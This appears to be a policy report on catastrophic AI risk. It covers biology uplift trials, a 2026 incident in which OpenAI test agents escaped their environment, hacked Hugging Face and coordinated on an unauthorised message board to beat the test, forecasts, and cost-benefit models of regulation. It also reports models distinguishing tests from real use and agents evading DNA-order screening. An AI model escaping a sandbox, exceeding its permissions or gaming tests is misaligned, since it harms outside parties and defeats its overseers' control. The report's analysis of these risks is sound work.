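Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave a randomly chosen half of them access to the internet and frontier AI models with their safety filters off. The others had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

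Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

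AI made a much larger difference to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems relevant to weapons to 10 novices from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific and programming experience. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the participants using them. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

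One explanation for the different results is that AI can supply knowledge but not practical skill. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any of the models, which supports this view. But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) studied transcripts from the same trial and found that the models often gave wrong advice. It also found that 2026 models were more accurate, so part of the barrier may already have gone. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. So although the trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models, it is weak evidence about those on sale now.

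The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a November 2026 trial in which 20 novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. It compares the help they got from Beam with the help from a rival model, Kimi K3, and concludes that neither gives novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, because a comparison of two models cannot show how much either adds to an internet search, and 20 people are too few to rule out a large effect.

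People with training may pose the greater danger, and trials with beginners do not measure it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents let experts test far more biological designs than before. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), agents outperformed the median human expert at several computer tasks, including evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. An attacker would still have to produce the weapon in quantity and release it effectively. No trial can safely measure those steps, so estimates of the overall risk will always depend partly on judgement.

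### Loss of control

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more access, more computing power and no interruptions. A capable system might therefore work around its operators even if nobody built it to be hostile. They would lose control only if they also could not readily stop it, and researchers disagree about whether future systems could be that hard to stop.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence about the early part of this story. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find a way to solve the test tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems on 11–13 July and also attacked one other outside service.

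The known damage was limited. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, along with internal credentials, a database and some code repositories. Hugging Face found that no unauthorised software change had reached its users. Dubach cautions that these findings do not rule out further access by the agents.

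METR's independent review found that about 700 agents, rather than the one or two previously thought, had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, where they worked out how to get past the test.

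OpenAI was slow to notice that agents it was running had attacked another company. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that unknown autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, three days later. It told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

Some people see the incident as a warning that worse could happen. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, hundreds of them did so together, and one of the world's leading AI companies missed it. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). They argue that the damage was small only because the agents had a limited goal, and that agents with the same freedom and a more destructive task could have done much more.

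Others stress that the damage was small and contained, and that the cause was ordinary. OpenAI had given its agents hacking tasks, and they hacked the wrong target. Better-sealed test environments, tighter permissions and closer monitoring would address that, and the case for them doesn't depend on a theory that machines seek power. Dubach's analysis gives this view some support, because it attributes the incident to the whole system of tools, permissions and monitoring as well as the model.

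The timing of the attack on Hugging Face supports those who see it as a warning. The recorded attack ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI took its first containment measures, so OpenAI's response cannot have kept the damage small. Hugging Face's defences, the agents' narrow goal or luck may have limited the damage. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

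But the incident is not a full case of loss of control. Although the agents acted against their operator's wishes, OpenAI was not trying to stop them during the attack, so nobody learned whether it could have. The claim that a more capable system would successfully resist being shut down is still an inference.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But Astra is also far better at hacking, so it isn't clearly safer, because it can do more damage when it does overstep.

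### Automated AI research

Automated AI research would cause harm indirectly. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, each better system would speed up the development of the next. A jump like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra might then take weeks instead of months, leaving companies little time to repair their networks and legislatures no time to respond.

Whether progress would accelerate depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling in capability takes 12 months. If faster research more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the last, seven doublings fit into four years, a 128-fold gain. If it doesn't, and each doubling takes 20 percent longer, only three fit, an eightfold gain.

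*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) looked at past progress in AI software and judged acceleration plausible, though very uncertain. The strongest objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. Experiments require chips, and chip factories take years to build no matter how good the software becomes.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. They measured a task's length by how long it took people. The length of task that the best models could complete in half of their attempts had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was about an hour in early 2025, and current models can complete much longer tasks.

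Results on separate tasks do not measure how much faster AI research as a whole is moving, and people's impressions are unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, Joel Becker and colleagues found that 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to want measurements as well as a company's impression of its own speed.

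The Zero Energy test also offers some evidence. AISI observed the Astra models forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks. This is research, but in a field where success is easy to recognise. Improving AI also requires choosing which of many expensive experiments to run. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber progress this year and sees no sign of a slowdown. But more chips and money could also explain fast progress, so speed alone does not show that AI is driving it.

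### Areas of agreement and estimates of probability

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write, comes closest to stating a scientific consensus. The February 2026 edition reports that capabilities are improving quickly but unevenly and that criminals and state-backed hackers already use AI. It notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. It also finds that testing has become harder because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

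The report's contributors disagree more about loss of control. The report judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant ways, and it found no agreement on how likely it is. It also left open whether AI would help cyber attackers or defenders more. The report was completed before both the July incident and the Zero Energy test.

Katja Grace and colleagues carried out the largest survey of researchers' estimates, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In late 2023 they wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 replied, about 15 percent. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 percent. The mean was about 16 percent because some people gave very high answers. Depending on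 the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

These numbers are rough. People worried about AI may have been more or less likely to reply, and nobody knows which. Another version of the question asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. The median answer was 10 percent, twice as high, even though this outcome is only part of the broader one. The survey shows that serious worry is common among AI researchers, but the 5 percent figure deserves little trust.

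People with good forecasting records are less worried. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a tournament with 169 participants, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people who have predicted world events unusually well) tried to persuade one another. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 percent and about 2 percent. The two groups barely moved closer together after months of argument. The organisers chose the participants, so there is no response rate to compare with the survey's.

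Neither superforecasters nor specialists have a good enough record on AI to settle the matter. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, forecasters instead overestimated how much AI would help. They expected 27 percent of people with AI and 12 percent of people without it to complete the core tasks, but the actual figures were about 5 and 7 percent.

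Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk varied notably less after forecasters saw the laboratory results and one another's estimates. The forecasters also predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. These estimates are imprecise, but a forecast tied to a result that someone can check is more useful to a legislator than a probability of extinction alone.

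### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case against treating AI as an exceptional danger. They accept that AI could change the world as much as electricity did. But they argue that the change will take decades, giving institutions time to adapt, and that governments can manage AI much as they have managed other powerful technologies.

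They first argue that AI spreads slowly, because a new model has little effect until someone builds a useful product from it and organisations change how they work. This takes longest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, airlines and their regulators demand evidence of reliability first. Some of that evidence comes only from experience. Self-driving cars, for example, needed years on real roads because no laboratory test could reproduce everything that happens there. Benchmark scores can therefore rise much faster than AI's influence.

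Narayanan and Kapoor also think slow diffusion makes loss of control less likely. To do catastrophic damage, an AI system needs power as well as intelligence, and someone usually has to give it that power. They think organisations will seldom do so before a system has proved reliable in less important work, because unreliable systems cost them money. They also expect ordinary engineering to keep systems in check, through limited permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, even if nobody finds a way to make a model's goals perfectly safe.

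They trust defences outside the model to counter deliberate misuse. A model cannot determine whether a persuasive email it is asked to write is for marketing or fraud, since the words may be identical. A mail filter or a bank has more context and can block the fraud whichever model wrote the email, whereas a safeguard inside one model doesn't stop an attacker from using another. Similarly, software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

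Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that resilience is a better policy than trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such restrictions fail once a single capable model leaks or a foreign developer catches up. Restrictions also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few systems. Stronger networks, better preparation for pandemics and good incident reporting would help whether or not an attacker used AI, and would still be worth having if forecasts of AI progress turned out wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor support some regulation, including transparency rules. Their argument counts mainly against licensing and other limits on who may build or release a model.

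Several results from 2026 support skeptics of catastrophic AI risk. Attacks have not increased as fast as AI's hacking ability, and companies have patched their software at record rates. Beginners with excellent AI advisers mostly failed in the laboratory, much as we would expect if AI's capabilities don't translate directly into real-world effects. The damage at Hugging Face was small.

The Zero Energy result counts against defences outside the model, because the network it tested was one. Experts had designed the network carefully, and both Astra models got through it every time. It had no live defenders, so the result is not decisive, but most small companies have none either. The July incident also weakens the essay's case, because the controls it recommends, limited permissions and monitoring, failed at a company with strong reasons to get them right. In biology, AI's skill at evading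 the checks on DNA orders weakens another outside defence.

Slow diffusion may make cyberattacks worse, even though it protects society from sudden upheaval in medicine or law. A hospital has to test a new AI security tool, train its staff and find the money before it can rely on the tool, while a criminal group can start using a new model the day it becomes available. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

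The case for resilience is stronger than the prediction that change will be slow. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) states that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But resilience depends partly on developers, who are usually the first to know what a new model can do. Hospitals and software companies can prepare in time only if they learn this before attackers have the model.

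## How the argument from catastrophic downside works

Nobody can reliably say how likely an AI catastrophe is. Supporters of regulation often reply that the possible loss is so large that even a small cut in its probability would be worth paying for. People reason in the same way when they pay for flood defences. A rule is worth having if the fall in probability it brings, multiplied by the loss, exceeds its cost:

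Δp × L > C

Here Δp is the fall in the yearly probability of the catastrophe, L is the loss if it happens, and C is the yearly cost of the rule.

### The break-even calculation

The test requires a money value for deaths. US government agencies use about $10 million per death when they assess safety rules, as Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*. This figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

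Suppose a rule costs $20 billion a year and may also delay $100 billion of benefits a year. An AI catastrophe that killed one million people would be a $10 trillion loss, and one that killed all eight billion people alive would be an $80 quadrillion loss. The table shows how much the rule must cut the yearly risk to break even.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Rule costs $20 billion | Rule also delays $100 billion of benefits |
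|---|---|---|
| One million | 0.2 percentage points | 1.2 percentage points |
| Eight billion | 0.25 in a million | 1.5 in a million |

The figures for one million deaths require a higher starting risk than is obvious, because a rule cannot remove more risk than there is. A rule can cut the yearly risk by 1.2 percentage points only if that risk is at least 1.2 percent, which is about 11 percent over a decade. Many people who worry about AI would think that estimate too high.

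The break-even point is much easier to reach for extinction. The superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38 percent risk by 2100 averages about 50 in a million per year, so the more expensive rule would break even by removing just 3 percent of that risk. The argument therefore relies mostly on the worst outcomes, for which the evidence is weakest.

The value the example places on each death is open to criticism. The total of $80 quadrillion is roughly 700 times the world's yearly output, so nobody could pay it, and people in poorer countries can afford to spend less on safety than Americans. But lowering the value to $1 million per death would raise the last figure in the table only to 15 in a million. The example can also be criticized for treating delayed benefits as lost. If the $100 billion arrived in full a year later, the delay would cost closer to a year's interest, except that people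 who died waiting would get nothing.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The basic test assumes that society decides once, using what it knows today. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher dropped that assumption in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam, for example, may learn later that the valley was worth more intact. If it builds now, it loses the chance to act on that knowledge. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "quasi-option value". Arrow and Fisher concluded that where this value is significant, an efficient policy will generally restrict the irreversible activity to some extent.

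Open-weight models are a clear AI example, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Suppose such a model has a 90 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it will bring $100 billion of benefits, $10 billion of them in the first year. If it isn't, it will cause $500 billion of harm. Releasing it now is worth $40 billion on average ($90 billion of expected benefit minus $50 billion of expected harm), so the release passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a year of testing would show whether the model is safe, the developer could wait and release it only if it is. Waiting is worth $81 billion on average (90 percent of the remaining $90 billion), because it gives up the first year's benefits but avoids all of the harm.

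Now suppose the developer could withdraw the model after $50 billion of harm, as it might if the model ran only on its own servers. Releasing it immediately would be worth $85 billion, slightly more than waiting. Waiting would also lose its advantage if the developer learned nothing from the tests, because it would face the same gamble a year later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty.

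Irreversibility therefore supports stricter treatment of open-weight models than of models that a company can switch off. It is also a much stronger argument for a delay with a testing programme than for a delay alone. The distinction between models is imperfect, because switching off a hosted model doesn't recall a virus that someone has already designed with it.

In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the same idea as paying a premium to keep the status quo while new information arrives. But in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he had pointed out the difficulty that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. A patient who goes without a drug for a year, for example, never gets that year back. Laws can be hard to reverse too. *Radical Optionality*, an essay that applies this reasoning to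 AI, recommends starting now to build the capacity to govern AI. The reasoning supports this more easily than it supports a detailed rulebook, because building capacity costs little and leaves later choices open.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

A single war or pandemic can kill more people than all the others in the same century combined. Statisticians say that such harms have "fat tails", meaning that the probability of an event falls slowly as its size grows. By contrast, no adult is ten times as tall as another, so the tallest person in a crowd barely affects its average height.

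The economist Martin Weitzman thought that fat tails could defeat ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) starts from the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In one common version, each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. Nobody knows how bad the future could be. The spread of possible outcomes is also uncertain, because people must estimate it from past experience that contains few disasters. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the evidence produces a distribution with a fat tail, even if each of the distributions being averaged has a thin one.

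As a simplified example, suppose each further halving of consumption is half as likely as the one before. An extra dollar becomes four times as valuable at each step while the probability falls by half, so each step adds twice as much to the dollar's expected value as the last, and the total has no limit. If each halving were instead sixteen times less likely than the one before, each step would add only a quarter as much as the last, and the total would be finite.

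In Weitzman's model the total is infinite. Taken literally, this result means that society should give up any amount today to guarantee itself one more unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman called it the "dismal theorem" and did not recommend following it literally. He capped the loss with a figure like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole, and showed that the answer then depends heavily on that figure. His practical conclusion was that vague knowledge of an extreme risk is a reason for a cautious society to take the risk more seriously.

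The economist William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate change, thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected to the assumption that the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. That assumption implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻²⁰.

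Nordhaus also tested whether real disasters have fat enough tails. He looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1 percent of cases, but larger falls quickly became rarer. With tails of roughly that shape, the theorem would hold only if people were much more averse to risk than economists usually find.

Nordhaus's objection to unlimited losses applies to AI, since even extinction would kill a finite number of living people. His data are less reassuring, because records of national output up to 2007 contain no AI catastrophe, and Weitzman's main point was that past experience is a poor guide to extremes that have not yet happened.

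Fat tails affect how to add up the risk from AI, even though the dismal theorem does not make the case for regulation unanswerable. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of killing a million people and a 0.01 percent chance of killing everyone. The smaller disaster accounts for 10,000 expected deaths and extinction for 800,000. An official who ignored every risk below one in a thousand would miss nearly all of the expected deaths.

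### When to plan for the worst case

Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, proposed two principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

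The strictest form of worst-case planning is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. In everyday life, this rule would forbid even crossing a road, because the worst outcome is being killed. The philosopher John Rawls thought it reasonable only in unusual conditions, when people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and could face an intolerable outcome under the other options.

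A duty to report AI incidents comes close to meeting Rawls's conditions, because the public gives up very little if the catastrophe was never going to happen. A halt of many years doesn't meet them, because it could deprive people of medical and economic gains they greatly value and has bad worst cases of its own. A pandemic might occur that a better model would have helped to stop, or a less careful country might take the lead in AI. If both choices could end in disaster, policymakers cannot use worst-case planning to choose between them without judging which disaster is more likely. Worst-case planning is therefore a defensible basis for precautions that require little sacrifice, but a poor one when the sacrifice is large.

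### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If a large enough loss can make up for any small probability, the argument seems able to justify anything. "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the problem in a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him but can't rule it out. The mugger keeps raising the promised reward until Pascal's expected gain is greater than the loss of the wallet, and Pascal hands it over. A campaigner could similarly persuade a legislature to act by describing ever worse disasters.

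Supporters of regulation often reply that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny, even by the superforecasters' estimate. This only partly answers the objection, because the test depends on how far a rule reduces the probability, and a single law might reduce it by a few in a million. Aviation regulators also act on very small probabilities, but they have crash records and engineering tests to show that their rules work.

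Limiting the loss that the calculation can count is a better defence. If the limit is eight billion lives, valued at $10 million each, a rule that cut the risk by one in a trillion would be worth only $80,000, and describing a worse disaster could not raise that figure. If the calculation also included 100 trillion future people, the same reduction would be worth $1 billion. Supporters can leave future people out without denying that they matter, because the lives of people now alive are enough to make small reductions valuable.

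Very small probabilities are also useless for choosing between policies, because they can favour either side. A law might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction and a similar chance of causing it, say by delaying an essential defence, and nobody could tell which chance was larger. It makes sense to count only dangers for which someone can describe how the harm would happen and point to relevant evidence. AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons meet that standard, unlike the mugger's promise.

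### Unreliable probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of many similar houses, but there are no similar past cases of AI causing human extinction. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and nobody can check how good they are at judging a kind of event that has never happened.

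In Weitzman's model, ignorance makes the tail fatter, which seems to answer them. But the model does not help show whether a particular law would reduce a danger, and people who know little about the danger usually know little about that too.

A legislator can partly avoid the problem by asking whether any credible probability would change the decision. Suppose a rule removes 1 percent of the yearly extinction risk. It is worth about $40 billion a year at the superforecasters' estimate and about $310 billion at the AI specialists' estimate of 3 percent by 2100. If the rule costs $20 billion a year, the benefit exceeds the cost at both estimates, so the disagreement about probability doesn't affect the decision. If it costs $120 billion, the benefit exceeds the cost only at the specialists' estimate.

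Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the 1 percent is also a guess, and that the true figure might be zero. This objection is a serious problem for burdensome restrictions based on an estimate of extinction risk. It matters less for rules that impose little burden and would also help with ordinary accidents, because they could be worthwhile even if the extinction risk were zero.

### Delayed cures

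Precaution can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. Suppose AI would eventually allow doctors to prevent a tenth of those deaths. A rule that delayed this by a year would lead to six million more deaths. Counting only lives, the rule would have to cut the chance of extinction by 750 in a million to offset them, which is 500 times the reduction needed when the delay cost $100 billion.

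This objection is strong against a long general halt but weaker against a month of safety tests on one new model, because researchers could keep using existing models during the tests.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, set the possible benefits of AI against the risk of extinction in two mathematical models. In the simpler model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep going until

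v = g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. It rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less need of extra money. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk each year, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10.

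How long society should run the AI depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming about 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, and society should stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having taken a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, already below 6, and society should never start. Jones says he made up both yearly risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

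In the second model, society makes one decision, and any catastrophe happens immediately. Adopting AI is worthwhile if

U(without AI) < (1 − δ) × U(with AI)

where U is the total welfare of everyone over time and δ is now the one-time chance that everyone dies. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that society should accept in return for different benefits.

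| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better than an average American's year now, so it isn't worth much danger. Longer life is worth far more, because halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and additional years don't lose value the way additional money does.

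This result gives the objection about delayed cures its best formal support. But Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so someone could accept the 29 percent figure and still want to delay AI. On his assumptions, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of about one person in 200, plus a smaller loss from slower growth. The delay would be worth it if that year's safety work cut the chance of extinction from, for example, 5 percent to 4 percent. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. An online extension of the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, added the option of a pause, and in the corrected version of its code, pausing is best in some cases.

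Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. People who think the chance of extinction is worse would accept less risk.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because all the later generations would live longer too. Few people would accept a nine-in-ten chance of extinction for any benefit, so this last figure is more useful as evidence of a problem with how the model adds up welfare than as a guide to policy.

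### How fast to adopt a risky technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might be harmful. In their model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new one will lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the new technology is.

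Society becomes more optimistic with each year that passes without a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, people initially put the chance that a disaster is coming at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, they put the chance at about 8 percent.

A sector should adopt the new technology when

B − A > p × s × [A/(r − a) + (d − 1)B/(r − b)]

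The left side is this year's gain from switching, where A is the sector's output with the old technology and B is its output with the new one. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. It is the product of p, the current yearly chance of a disaster, s, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the long-run cost of being stuck. That cost is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Here d is the damage per unit of new output, a and b are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and r is the discount rate.

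Sectors where the new technology would do the least damage should adopt it first, and adoption should speed up as the fear of disaster fades. In the numerical example, the damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and each sector using the new technology has a 50 percent chance of getting stuck with it. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years, compared with almost 60 if the new one grows by 3.8 percent.

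Counterintuitively, a better technology should spread more slowly, because faster growth also makes the possible damage grow faster, and a short delay matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about each one. The government could instead keep the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk looks low enough. This is better than no regulation, though it generally does not achieve the ideal pace of adoption.

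Different assumptions can reverse the case for going slowly. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption. If rules can prevent the misuse itself, fast adoption may also be best. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. If people instead learn mainly by using it, they will learn little by waiting, and early trials in a few sectors become more valuable.

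The model best fits harm that comes from widespread use of AI, for example in schools or offices, and Acemoglu and Lensman see it as support for the EU's stricter rules on high-risk uses. But a terrorist group could use AI to design a virus even if no school or office had adopted the technology, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a developer's own test. Rules that slow adoption by ordinary businesses would do little about either danger, so the model supports sector rules more directly than rules for frontier developers.

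Other models support acting after harm occurs. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that measures such as liability outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios.

### From a large loss to a useful law

A large possible loss makes it valuable to reduce the risk, but it doesn't show that a given law would do so. Nordhaus made this criticism of the dismal theorem, noting that the analysis behind it includes no policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, the damage they could do would not be a reason to choose one policy over another.

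Jones's 2025 paper shows how much depends on effectiveness. It assumes that AI will be developed and asks what share of income, s, society should spend on making it safer. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, δ is the remaining risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Jones offers 0.01, 1 percent and 180 as cautious values, which give a share of just under 2 percent of national income.

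In the paper's main scenario, the best share is 15.8 percent a year for ten years. This assumes that half of the risk is avoidable and that spending a full year's national income would remove half of the avoidable part. Nobody has measured either figure. If the spending were one-fifth as effective, the best amount would be zero, even with the same danger and value of life. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. The average share was 8.1 percent, but in a third of the simulations the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was low or the spending did too little to reduce it.

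A law on frontier models can prevent a catastrophe only if it covers the dangerous model, a test reveals the danger, someone acts on the result in time, and the action works. If each hypothetically had a 60 percent chance, the law would prevent about 13 percent of catastrophes. Under a transparency law, acting on a bad test result is mainly up to the developer.

A law could even raise the risk, for example by moving development to less careful companies or diverting safety researchers to paperwork. The size of the possible loss would then count against the law. If each death is valued at $10 million, a law that raised the yearly chance of extinction by 1.5 in a million would cause $120 billion of expected harm a year, in addition to its running costs.

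## Why competition and liability law may leave too much risk

A company deciding how much to spend on safety weighs the expense against its own likely losses, but most of the losses from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Economists call such harm to others an externality. For example, a factory that pays nothing for the smoke it blows over a town will make more smoke than it should, even if its owners are decent people.

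### A safeguard that no company would buy

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $5 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard reduces society's expected losses by $10 billion, twice its cost. But a developer worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, whatever a court orders it to pay. The safeguard reduces the developer's own expected losses by at most $1 billion, so a developer that considers only its own finances won't buy it.

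The same goes for any safeguard with this effect that costs between $1 billion and $10 billion. The $5 billion safeguard would pay for itself only if the company were worth more than $5 trillion. A startup worth $50 billion would save at most $50 million.

The wish of people who run AI companies to stay alive adds little to the value they place on the safeguard, though some observers find it reassuring. If the catastrophe were certain to kill all 10,000 of a developer's staff, and each valued their own life at $10 million, the safeguard would be worth another $100 million to them. Managers who also care about strangers, as some clearly do, would spend more, but how much more they can spend depends on their competitors.

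### How a race lowers safety

A company that stops to install a safeguard may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and a maximum of μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

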